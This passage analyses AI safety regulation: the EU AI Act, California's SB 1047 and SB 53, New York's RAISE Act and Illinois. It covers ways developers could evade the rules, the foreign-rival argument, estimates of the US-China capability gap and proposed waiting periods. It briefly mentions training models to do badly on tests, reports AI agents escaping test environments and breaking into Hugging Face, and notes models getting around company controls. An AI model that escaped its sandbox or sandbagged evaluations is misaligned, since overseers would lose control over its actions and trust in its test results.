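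A second approach is to claim an exemption, for instance by labelling commercial work as scientific research. Yew and colleagues compare this with Japan's use of a research exemption to kill about 330 whales a year. The AI Act also exempts some open-source models from certain duties, but not models with systemic risk, so the exemption is of little use to a frontier developer.

A developer could also avoid these rules by moving its model into a less regulated category. It could train a large model, use it to teach a smaller one, and sell only the smaller model, whose own training stayed below the regulatory threshold. Or it could choose tests that make a model look less capable, or train the model to do badly on tests.

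Yew and colleagues had found little evidence of companies using these strategies under the AI Act. The Act was still new, and no court had interpreted it. Some of the strategies may fail when a court does. For a frontier developer, selling only the smaller model looks the most practical, since the company can keep the larger one for internal use.

### A model used only inside the company

The EU AI Act (2024)'s duties for general-purpose models begin when a company places the model on the market. Article 2 excludes earlier research, testing and development, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. But a model can be dangerous before then, because thieves could copy its weights, an employee could misuse it, or it could get around the company's controls.

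A hypothetical London company has annual revenue above $500 million and already sells an older model in Europe, California and New York. In 2027 it trains a new model in Canada with 3 × 10^26 operations. For a year, its London staff use the new model to write software and help design a successor. In 2028 the company starts selling the new model everywhere.

| Stage | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act | A site rule in Canada, if there were one |
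|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Little or nothing | Framework must cover the model | Nothing | Regulator reviews the plan before training |
| Year of internal use | Probably nothing | Regular summaries of internal risks | Nothing | Inspections, and power to stop the computers |
| Sale | Full duties for the model | Public report on the model | Public report and disclosure statement | Inspections continue |

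It is not quite certain whether the EU would apply the Act's duties during the year of internal use. According to one of the Act's recitals, the duties do not apply to a model used for purely internal processes, provided that the processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. If the model wrote most of the code in software that the company sold in Europe, a regulator might argue that this use was essential. A voluntary EU code, which several leading developers signed in 2025, also calls for them to assess risks during development. A signatory that planned to sell the model in Europe would probably do some of the work early.

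SB 53 is the only one of the three laws whose wording clearly covers the whole year. Large developers must cover internal use in their frameworks and send California summaries of their risk assessments, normally every three months. The company could object that California was regulating work in London on a model that no Californian could use, but that objection would be much weaker if its headquarters were in San Francisco. New York requires similar summaries, but its scope clause excludes the new model until it goes on sale there. The law would apply from the start if one engineer in a New York office had helped to develop the model.

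A Canadian site rule modelled on chemical safety law would apply to the model from the beginning, regardless of who owned it or whether it was for sale. But the rule would cover only the work done in Canada, so after training, the company could send the weights to another country and use the model there.

Sale rules can cover conduct before the sale, as Proposition 12 did when it made the sale of pork depend on how farmers had kept their pigs. The EU could similarly refuse entry to a model unless its developer showed that it had followed an adequate safety plan since training began. This would give a developer that hoped to sell in Europe a reason to take precautions during the internal year, although a regulator who checked the records in 2028 could not undo a theft in 2027. The rule would not constrain a company that never meant to sell the model and earned its money from software or drugs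 the model helped design.

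## The argument from foreign rivals

A rule attached to sales covers any developer that sells in a particular market, but a foreign developer can avoid it by selling elsewhere or working for its own government. Opponents of AI safety rules often warn that such developers would gain on those that comply. The full argument has four premises.

1. A safety rule slows the developers that have to follow it.
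2. The delay is long enough to change who leads.
3. Foreign rivals do not suffer an equal delay.
4. The rivals' gain would do more harm than the rule prevents.

Conclusion: the government should reject or weaken the rule.

This argument does not depend on developers relocating, so it applies even to those that cannot easily leave the United States. Long power contracts make it expensive for Anthropic to leave Indiana, but they don't help it stay ahead of a company in Beijing. American legislators who hear the argument usually think of China. In Europe, companies also make the argument about American rivals.

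### What a safety plan costs

The blogger Scott Alexander estimated the cost of safety laws such as SB 53 in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025). He put the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test AI models for dangerous abilities, at $5 million and $15 million. A large developer might spend $25 million on the same work because it pays higher salaries. That is a thousandth of the $25 billion or more that he expected OpenAI to spend on training GPT-6.

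People at AI companies told Alexander that staff time, complexity and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested the total would be about 1 percent of training costs. Later rules requiring outside audits and ways to verify where chips are might add another 1 percent.

Alexander assumed that the United States had ten times as much compute as China and equated that lead with one to two years of progress. If rules make training 2 percent more expensive, the same money buys about 2 percent less of it, and the lead falls from tenfold to about 9.8-fold. On Alexander's scale, this shortens the lead by three to six days.

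These estimates are informal, but large errors in them wouldn't change the conclusion. Even a 10 percent cost would set a developer back by only two to four weeks. A law like SB 53 probably slows developers a little, but not enough to change who leads.

A compulsory wait is different because a developer can't shorten it by spending more. The bills Alexander discussed did not include one, but in November 2026 the head of a leading developer proposed that legislators require one.

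### The 2026 slowdown debate

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, reports that OpenAI later notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He was worried about the Hugging Face incident and about recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI models helps build a better one. The essay proposed that developers slow down in three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the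 pace of progress, with government help where the law made such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Amodei also asked the US government to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, so the plan would slow American developers while making it harder for Chinese ones to catch up.

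Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose SpaceX owns a rival developer, backed the call. Their support is some evidence that they didn't expect a slowdown to ruin their companies. But a chief executive may accept a limit that also binds domestic competitors, so their support doesn't settle whether the United States as a whole would lose ground to China.

President Trump answered that whoever wins AI, wins. In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) agreed and argued that the plan would hurt the United States by delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Leavy argued that it would also discourage American companies from publishing open models, because nobody can withdraw a model once others have downloaded it. Leavy thought China was already ahead in open models, and noted that the Chinese model Qwen had been downloaded three billion times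 in six months. Download counts exaggerate the number of users, since automated systems fetch the same files repeatedly, but Chinese open models are clearly popular.

China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony", according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Critics in the two countries may have disagreed about whom the plan would help because Leavy was reacting to its limits on American companies, while the ministry was reacting to its limits on Chinese ones.

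At the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined possible legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies. It would also impose a waiting period, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic would try a 14-day version itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that OpenAI also wanted to pace development.

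Amodei still opposed a complete pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Amodei therefore accepts part of the foreign-rival argument, and disagrees with Leavy largely about how long the United States can delay AI development without losing its lead.

### How far ahead the United States is

Most recent estimates put the best Chinese models four to nine months behind the best American ones. Volz and Metz (2026), in *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge*, report that Western experts generally say around six months. Epoch AI finds an average gap of seven months since 2023. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggests the gap could be up to nine months as the United States tightens chip controls and cracks down on the copying of its models.

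The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, explains its method in the most detail. It gives many models the same tasks and calculates a difficulty score for each task and an ability score for each model, much as examiners do with exam questions and students. It then finds when American models first reached the Chinese model's score. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model released that spring, about eight months behind American models. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that another Chinese model, released in June, roughly matched an American model from the previous December. On hacking tasks, it matched one from February.

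Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, also looked at hacking and found a slightly larger gap between the best open-weight model and the best closed ones.

| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and leading American models | about 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models, overall | about 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models, hacking | about 4 months |
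| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Volz and Metz, September 2026 | General view of Western experts | around 6 months |

The measured gap depends heavily on the choice of tests. DeepSeek's model looked about two months behind on the tests that DeepSeek reported. CAISI found a gap of eight months using tests it had chosen in advance, including some that developers could not have seen. CAISI's ability scores imply that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time.

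Gaps given as percentages can be misleading. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the difference in performance at around 3 percent, a record low. But DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96 percent on one of CAISI's school mathematics tests, and scores that high leave hardly any room for a gap. On a private programming test, GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 percent.

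Models that users rate equally can also differ in ability. In July, the Chinese model Kimi K3 tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the text ranking on Arena, where users vote for the answer they prefer, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). But British and American government testers found Kimi K3 far behind the leading American models at hacking, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports.

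Even with perfect tests, analysts would get different estimates of the gap between Chinese and American models. Companies release models at irregular intervals, so an analyst has to compare a Chinese model with the next American model above it, the next one below it, or a line drawn through all of them, as scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Most of these estimates also cover only released models, and either country may have better ones in private use.

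### Sixty days against seven months

A single wait of 60 to 90 days would use up two or three months of a seven-month lead. But the wait would apply again to each big improvement, so the total delay could be longer.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, modelled the proposal on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland estimated that a wait starting in January 2027 and applying to every improvement would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The total delay is shorter than the sum of the waits because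 researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

If China continued at full speed, a four-month delay would cut a seven-month lead to three months and eliminate a four-month lead. Opponents of a waiting period therefore have a much better case than opponents of SB 53. The models behind these figures are highly uncertain, as Lifland says, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of about twenty for the delay to be only the few days in Alexander's example.

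Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in 2026. If a legal rule that slowed work also prevented some of these setbacks, the net delay would be smaller. But a sensible developer would already try to avoid them, so the rule helps only where competition has made companies careless.

Lifland thinks the proposed wait is too short. Making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, and no estimate puts the United States that far ahead. The longer a slowdown has to last, the harder it is for one country to carry it out alone. Lifland concludes that the United States needs an agreement with China.

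### A lead in computing power

Parrack argues that the few months' lead in models is not America's main advantage. By Parrack's count, the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. The national shares that Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) give in *The Epoch Brief* imply a ratio closer to seven to one, which is still large.

A leading American developer has roughly 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart. Extra chips don't speed up research in proportion, because some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. Parrack estimates that this advantage makes research about 1.9 times as fast when both developers' models are equally good. An American developer could then cut the compute it uses for research by about 70 percent and still keep pace with the Chinese one. It could use the freed compute for safety work or to serve customers.

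Suppose China has one unit of compute and the United States has nine. If China puts half a unit into research, the United States can match it and still have 8.5 units left to run AI for businesses and the military, 17 times what China has left. Parrack infers that the United States has room to slow down.

Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute while the United States could not. On the earlier estimates of who has the world's chips, a single project using all of China's chips might have as much compute as either OpenAI or Anthropic. However, China would have to take those chips away from all their other uses.

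The advantage also depends on export controls. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of how much new compute each country would add in 2026.

| Assumption | New American compute for each unit of new Chinese compute |
|---|---|
| No smuggling of chips into China | 31 |
| Smuggling continues at its usual rate | 10 |
| The United States also lets companies sell China advanced chips | about 2 |

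Smuggling has continued. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. Alexander most sharply criticizes people who oppose safety rules because of China but support selling it advanced chips. A safety rule that reduces a tenfold lead by 2 percent leaves it at 9.8, while the chip sales in this projection reduce it to about 2.

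A lead in compute does not fully make up for lost time. If a law makes a developer wait 60 days before using a new model, more chips let it run more experiments with the old one, but they do not shorten the wait.

### Copying and theft

Subtracting the American delay from the American lead assumes that China would progress just as fast if the United States slowed down. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) challenges this assumption. It divides Chinese progress into a homegrown part, which comes from China's own chips, data and researchers, and a part that comes from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training a model on the answers of a better one). If American developers released better models more slowly, Chinese developers would have less to copy.

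A simple calculation of how much this could matter starts with a seven-month American lead and a waiting period that delays American developers by four months.

| Share of Chinese progress that depends on new American models | American lead after the delay |
|---|---|
| None | 3 months |
| Half | 5 months |
| All | 7 months |

Nobody knows the true share. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so much weaker at hacking than expected from its general results. If so, copying helps a follower more with some abilities than with others. Heavy copying also makes a lead less valuable, because a rival can pick up each advance soon after the leader has paid for it.

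The waiting period might help a foreign company that copies American models. As Amodei describes it, a developer could not use a new model for capabilities research during the wait, but it might still sell access to customers. A Chinese company that obtained the model's answers could use them in its own research from the first day. American developers would need to control access more tightly to avoid giving rivals this head start.

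Theft of a model's weights could erase an American developer's lead at once, however fast the developer had been moving. Parrack, citing a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, argues that leading developers are not on course to withstand attempted theft by a determined foreign government. A slowdown would give them time to improve security. Even a modest safety law such as SB 53 can help, since its security disclosures might preserve more of the American lead than its paperwork takes away.

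### China's own rules

China regulates its own AI developers. Since August 2023, its Interim Measures for generative AI services have required companies to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before offering the public a service that could influence public opinion. Officials had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. A 2024 technical standard calls for companies to compile a bank of forbidden questions and check that their model refuses at least 95 percent of a sample. The standard's list of banned content begins with calls to subvert the state but also covers discrimination and invasions of privacy.

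These rules can delay a launch, and they add work that American companies don't have. But they exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in China, so they would do little to slow internal research, the target of Amodei's waiting period. In 2024 Zhipu, now called Z.ai, joined American companies in promising to publish a safety framework, but the promise was voluntary.

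The premise that rivals are not slowed equally is therefore right about research rules, but it leaves out the chip shortage, which probably slows Chinese developers far more than SB 53 slows American ones.

### Which harm is greater

The last premise compares two harms, and the one people fear most is military. A country with better AI might find weaknesses in its enemy's computer systems first, or design weapons faster. If AI also speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could grow. If a country progressed twice as fast as its rival, its lead would grow each year by six months at its own pace, or a year at its rival's.

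In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. Factories, energy, engineers and alliances also matter in war. China's strategy seems to fit this view. According to Alexander, China is willing to have models one or two years behind America's if it can put them into robots, drones and factories faster. If so, a safety rule for the largest developers would barely affect the race to deploy AI, which is the one China hopes to win.

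Safety rules could also push users towards riskier products. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 never refused tasks that involved building software attacks and answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did. If a strict rule made American models worse or more expensive, some customers might switch to models like GLM-5.2, much as American car batteries went to Mexican recyclers with weaker pollution rules.

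Some foreign models are available whatever American legislators do. Bogaart and colleagues report that the foreign model GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. A rule that keeps an American model from helping hackers may therefore delay them by only a few months, until a foreign model can help them instead. That delay is still useful if software companies use it to fix their products.

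In the 2025 essay *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, law professor Gilad Abiri rejects the idea of giving up safety to stay ahead. Abiri argues that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months, so a country that drops its safeguards gives up lasting protection for an advantage that soon disappears. Clear rules can even help companies by reducing uncertainty. Abiri also thinks that deregulation makes every country less secure, because it spreads tools for propaganda and biological weapons and makes it more likely that someone builds an AI system nobody can control.

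Critics of this view can fairly reply that a 2 percent gap may reflect easy tests, as in CAISI's results, and that a short lead could matter greatly during rapid self-improvement. Clear rules are also more likely to help companies if they require disclosure than if they require a delay. Abiri's point about security is harder to answer, because being first does not protect a country from an accident with its own model. Anyone making the foreign-rival argument therefore needs to estimate how likely such accidents are.

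Companies that make the argument have an interest in leaving that estimate out. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing to China to 2017 and argues that the story of a race may rest on misconceptions about China's goals. The companies could still be right, but their interest in the outcome gives legislators reason to ask for figures.

### Refineries have foreign rivals too

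A refinery also competes with plants abroad that may follow weaker safety rules. In the earlier example, a rule costs a refinery $50 million a year. If the refinery processes 200,000 barrels of oil a day, the rule adds about 68 cents to the cost of each barrel. A foreign refinery without that cost could gain sales, and a struggling domestic one might close. Governments require safety reports from refineries despite this risk.

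The harms are easier to compare for refineries than for AI. If a foreign refinery sells more petrol because of a safety rule, the importing country loses some jobs and depends more on imports, which could matter in a war. In return, the rule makes the people who live beside its own refineries safer. With AI, both the danger the rule prevents and the danger from a rival's success can cross borders.

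A refinery that loses customers to a foreign company can win them back when prices change, because selling more petrol does not help that company build a much better refinery next time. An AI developer that falls behind may not be able to catch up if models become much better at building their successors, but the waiting period is meant to prevent that kind of runaway progress.

Governments can protect domestic producers by charging for imports made under weaker rules, as the European Union now does for the carbon emitted in making steel and cement. For AI, a government can apply the same rules to all models sold in its market, whether domestic or foreign. Neither method helps against a model that a foreign army uses in its own country.

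## Foreign-rival and relocation claims in US state legislation

Since 2024, companies, investors and trade groups have told state legislators that AI safety laws would drive developers away and help China. California's governor vetoed the first bill they fought, SB 1047, in 2024. California then passed SB 53 in 2025, New York enacted the RAISE Act that December, and Illinois followed in 2026.

### California's first attempt

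State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (California Legislature, 2024), in February 2024. Later versions covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have to write a safety and security protocol (the bill's name for a safety framework), test whether a model could cause catastrophic harm, use outside auditors, and be able to shut down any model still in their possession.

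Opponents predicted that companies and workers would leave California. Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, wrote that companies outside the state would escape the bill's burden, creating a "massive incentive" to move work elsewhere. Google told lawmakers that California would become one of the world's "least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to Local News Matters. In a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Representative Zoe Lofgren of San Jose saw a real risk that companies would incorporate elsewhere or not release their models in California. OpenAI (2024) warned that the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave.

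Not all of these moves would have helped a developer avoid the bill. Incorporating in another state would have made no difference, and an engineer who left might have gone to another company that the bill also covered.

The California Chamber of Commerce's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy/Industry, Study Concludes* (2024) cited a conclusion by the consultancy Encina Advisors that substantial parts of the state's AI-related industries would close or leave. In support, the chamber reported that one AI-related sector employed 111,259 people in California and generated about $1.86 billion a year in state income tax.

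Those figures show what California would lose if the whole sector disappeared, but not how likely that was. In the earlier bargaining example, legislators needed to know both. If the bill had driven out 5 percent of those jobs, at average wages, the state would have lost about $93 million a year in income tax. The sector had 3,496 workplaces, and very few of them could have belonged to companies that trained models costing $100 million to train.

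Some opponents of SB 1047 also made the foreign-rival argument. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote that Chinese companies were rapidly catching up, so this was the worst time to add burdens. OpenAI argued that a federal framework would help the United States keep its advantage over China. OpenAI's argument was mainly about which government should regulate, since a federal safety rule could slow American developers just as much as a state one. Neither company estimated how far the bill would set American developers back.

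### Would moving have avoided the bill?

Wiener's main reply was that leaving California would not exempt a developer from the bill. In Wiener (2024), *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, the senator wrote that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it had its headquarters. To avoid the bill, a developer would have to stop doing business in the world's fifth-largest economy. When OpenAI suggested that companies might leave, Wiener called it a "tired argument", according to Fortune (2024).

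Andreessen Horowitz answered that the bill's text did not require a developer to do business in California or have any other connection with the state. The firm argued that a developer could therefore avoid the bill by moving out of California, because courts presume that a state's laws stop at its borders.

The firm had a point about the wording, and SB 53 later had the same gap. But a developer with many Californian customers would have taken a considerable risk by relying on it. Wiener's reply was therefore probably right about companies like OpenAI, though the bill should have stated the rule he described.

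Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) identifies provisions that opponents misrepresented, including the range of developers covered. Hearing that the bill would apply to them gave start-ups more reason to fear it than its text did.

In Wiener (2024), *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, the senator also told Lofgren that people had made similar predictions about California's data privacy law, and that such predictions had consistently proved false. California remained the centre of the industry, but some companies could still have left.

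Andreessen Horowitz gave the opposite account, naming Tesla and HP among the companies that had moved their headquarters or built major facilities elsewhere and noting that San Francisco and San Jose lost technology jobs between 2022 and 2023. The job figures cover the whole technology industry, and AI was different. According to the chamber's own figures, Bay Area AI start-ups received $27.4 billion in 2023, or 52.6 percent of the world total.

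### What the legislature removed

The legislature changed SB 1047 several times, and not every change weakened it. According to the California Assembly's analysis, one set of amendments removed the "limited duty exemption", which would have let a developer avoid most duties for a model it judged safe enough. The largest concessions came on 15 August 2024.

| Subject | Before the August amendments | After them |
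|---|---|---|
| False statements to the state | Perjury, which is a crime | Civil penalties only |
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | Attorney general, with some work for an existing agency |
| Legal standard | "Reasonable assurance" of safety | "Reasonable care" |
| Safety protocol | Sent in full to the new division | Published, with the full text available to the attorney general |
| Companies that modify someone else's model | Covered above 3 × 10^25 operations | Covered only if they also spent at least $10 million |

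Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) and TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* describe most of these changes. The sponsor's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains that "reasonable care" is the most common standard in existing liability law.

TechRepublic's headline credits Anthropic, and the company's letters largely support this. In July, Anthropic (2024) offered to support the bill if legislators removed the new division and the references to perjury, and limited what the state could do before any harm occurred. Its main reason was that nobody yet knew the best safety practices. Anthropic's own safety policy was less than a year old, and the company had found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product, so state officials with less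 experience might require the wrong precautions.

Anthropic did not threaten to leave California. It wrote that its version of the bill would preserve American competitiveness, so it knew of the foreign-rival argument, but its case for the cuts did not depend on that argument.

SB 1047's perjury clause has the clearest link to the relocation claim. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* called the threat of perjury charges a sure way to make developers flee. But Anthropic objected to the clause because the bill could achieve its aims without it, and Campus Technology links its removal to worries about misuse of criminal penalties, so legislators could have dropped it without believing that anyone would leave.

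Anthropic did not get all the changes it wanted. In a second letter, on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) described the new version as about halfway between its proposal and the original bill. The attorney general could still ask a court to enforce the bill before any harm occurred, and developers still had only a short time to report incidents. Anthropic nonetheless thought the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its drawbacks.

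The amendments did much less to persuade other opponents. On 19 August, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) welcomed the changes but told the Assembly's speaker that substantial problems remained. Two days later, OpenAI sent its letter warning that engineers would leave. The letter objected to a state regulating these risks at all, which no amendment to a state bill could fix. It did not acknowledge that the legislature had removed the perjury clause and the new division, which suggests that neither was OpenAI's main concern.

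### The veto

The legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. CCIA, a technology trade association, was part of a coalition that had asked for the veto, arguing in part that the bill threatened California's position as home to the world's leading AI companies (CCIA, 2024).

Newsom (2024), *SB 1047 Veto Message*, mentions neither companies leaving California nor China. The governor objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it did not take into account whether a model was being used for risky work. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and thought a California-only approach might be justified if Congress did nothing.

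This explanation doesn't quite fit Newsom's decision a year later to sign SB 53, which also reserves its main duties for the largest developers. If that focus had been the decisive problem, SB 53 should have been at least as objectionable. SB 53's milder duties probably mattered more to Newsom than he indicated in his veto message.

Concern about relocation may have contributed to Newsom's veto. He began the case in his veto message by noting that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, a figure the chamber had used to warn of what the state could lose. A governor can also respond to an exit threat without admitting it. But the industry had other ways to pressure Newsom, so fear of losing companies is only one possible explanation. ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures* describes the veto as a win for technology companies,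 which had spent a year lobbying against the bill alongside the chamber.

### SB 53 and a different kind of pressure

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of AI experts to recommend a new approach. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, at first contained only whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. Both came from SB 1047, and Lofgren had supported both ideas while opposing the rest of that bill. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) had reported that the large technology companies said little against the whistleblower protections.

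In July 2025 Wiener amended SB 53 to require AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *What They Are Saying* presents these requirements as the expert group's recommendations. By this account, the bill's lighter approach came at least partly from expert advice rather than fear of relocation, although the experts were working for a governor who had just vetoed a stricter bill.

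In August 2025, OpenAI wrote to Newsom asking California to treat developers as compliant if they had joined a European code of practice or a federal safety agreement. It also compared the contest with China to the space race, which it said would have been much harder to win under differing state rules. This was again partly an objection to following several sets of rules, which a developer might raise without objecting to any one state's safety law.

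In September Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53. It preferred a federal law but thought AI would keep advancing before Washington agreed on one. KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* reported that Anthropic was the first large AI company to back the bill, which business and technology groups still opposed.

SB 53 resembles the bill that Anthropic had offered to support in 2024. Developers publish a safety plan and decide what goes in it, and the state can punish them for misrepresenting whether they follow it. They have 15 days to report a serious incident, the deadline that Anthropic had proposed. But SB 53 is weaker on liability, because Anthropic had also wanted developers to share liability for a catastrophe if a poor safety plan contributed to it, and the law has no such rule.

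Before passing the bill, legislators also removed a requirement for yearly outside audits starting in 2030. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, lower than in the version of SB 1047 that Andreessen Horowitz criticised. That version allowed fines of up to 10 percent of the computing cost of training the model for a first violation and 30 percent for a later one, or $10 million and $30 million for a model with a computing cost of $100 million.

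*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of SB 53 to lobbying by the technology industry. *Calif. Gov. Gavin Newsom faces tidal wave of tech money* (Wolffe) reports that Meta and other technology companies had also launched three political funds with a combined $200 million. One of Meta's funds was for electing AI-friendly candidates in California.

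In Hirschman's terms, this spending is voice rather than exit, since a company that spends money on California's legislative elections presumably expects to remain subject to the state's laws. It also gave the industry a source of power that did not depend on mobility. The owner of a refinery that cannot be moved could spend the same money on the same elections.

### New York and Illinois

When New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, Anjney Midha, then a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, said the bill would hurt the United States while its adversaries raced ahead. Some people also suggested that developers might withhold their models from New Yorkers. Assemblymember Alex Bores, one of the bill's sponsors, saw no economic reason for them to do so in a state with such a large economy.

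Legislators had removed a requirement for outside audits before that vote. The bill still barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to rewrite it. The new version dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Hochul presented the result as a common standard with California. Much of the text does follow SB 53, but New York could also have been consistent with California while adding stronger duties. The weaker provisions suited the companies that had lobbied against the bill.

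In November 2025 Leading the Future, a political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, chose Bores's campaign for Congress as its first target.

ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that Illinois's AI bill borrowed from California's and New York's laws but also required an independent auditor to check whether developers follow their own policies. California and New York had each removed audits from their bills. The Illinois legislature passed the bill almost unanimously. When President Trump threatened states that regulated AI, the bill's sponsor, State Senator Mary Edly-Allen, replied that Illinois was "pretty independent".

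Illinois strengthened its rules, although states might be expected to weaken theirs to avoid losing developers to one another. This may be partly because Illinois had less to lose than California, which had far more jobs at risk. None of the leading frontier developers has its headquarters in Illinois, so a threat to leave would have little effect there, and developers still want the state's customers. This is only one comparison, however, and Illinois also acted after two other states had shown that such a law could pass.

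### Has a law driven any developer out?

No frontier developer is known to have left California, New York or Illinois because the state passed an AI safety law. In October 2025, a few weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, OpenAI promised California's attorney general that it would keep its headquarters in the state. Anthropic remains in San Francisco.

The best evidence of a possible response came before any of the laws passed. The Digital Insider's *OpenAI warns California's AI bill threatens US innovation* reported in 2024 that OpenAI had paused plans to expand its San Francisco offices because of the uncertain rules. If the report was right, this was a small and temporary diversion, since by 2025 OpenAI was spending millions on new offices in the city.

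Elon Musk's actions in 2024 are awkward for both sides of the debate over relocation. In July, he announced that SpaceX and the social network X would move their headquarters from California to Texas, and blamed a state law about schools and transgender pupils. This shows that a technology company's owner may leave a state over a law. But a month later he publicly supported SB 1047, although his AI company would have had to comply with it.

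The lack of departures is much better evidence about SB 53 than about SB 1047. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the stricter bill, so nobody had to decide whether to stay under it. New York's law does not take effect until January 2027, so developers have not had to comply with it either.

### Attempts to override the states

A single national rule would resolve many of the companies' complaints about state laws. A developer could not avoid it by moving from San Francisco to Austin, and would not have to compare 50 sets of requirements. But the first federal proposals would have blocked state rules without replacing them.

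In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws. Senator Ted Cruz, its leading supporter in the Senate, argued that the United States would beat China by innovating faster rather than burdening its developers. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Later that year, supporters tried and failed to add a similar measure to the annual defence bill.

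Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed an executive order directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that were more than "minimally burdensome". He also threatened in the order to withhold some federal grants, including broadband grants, from states with AI laws. He relied on the foreign-rival argument. ABC News reports that he considered a clutter of state rules too risky during a race with China.

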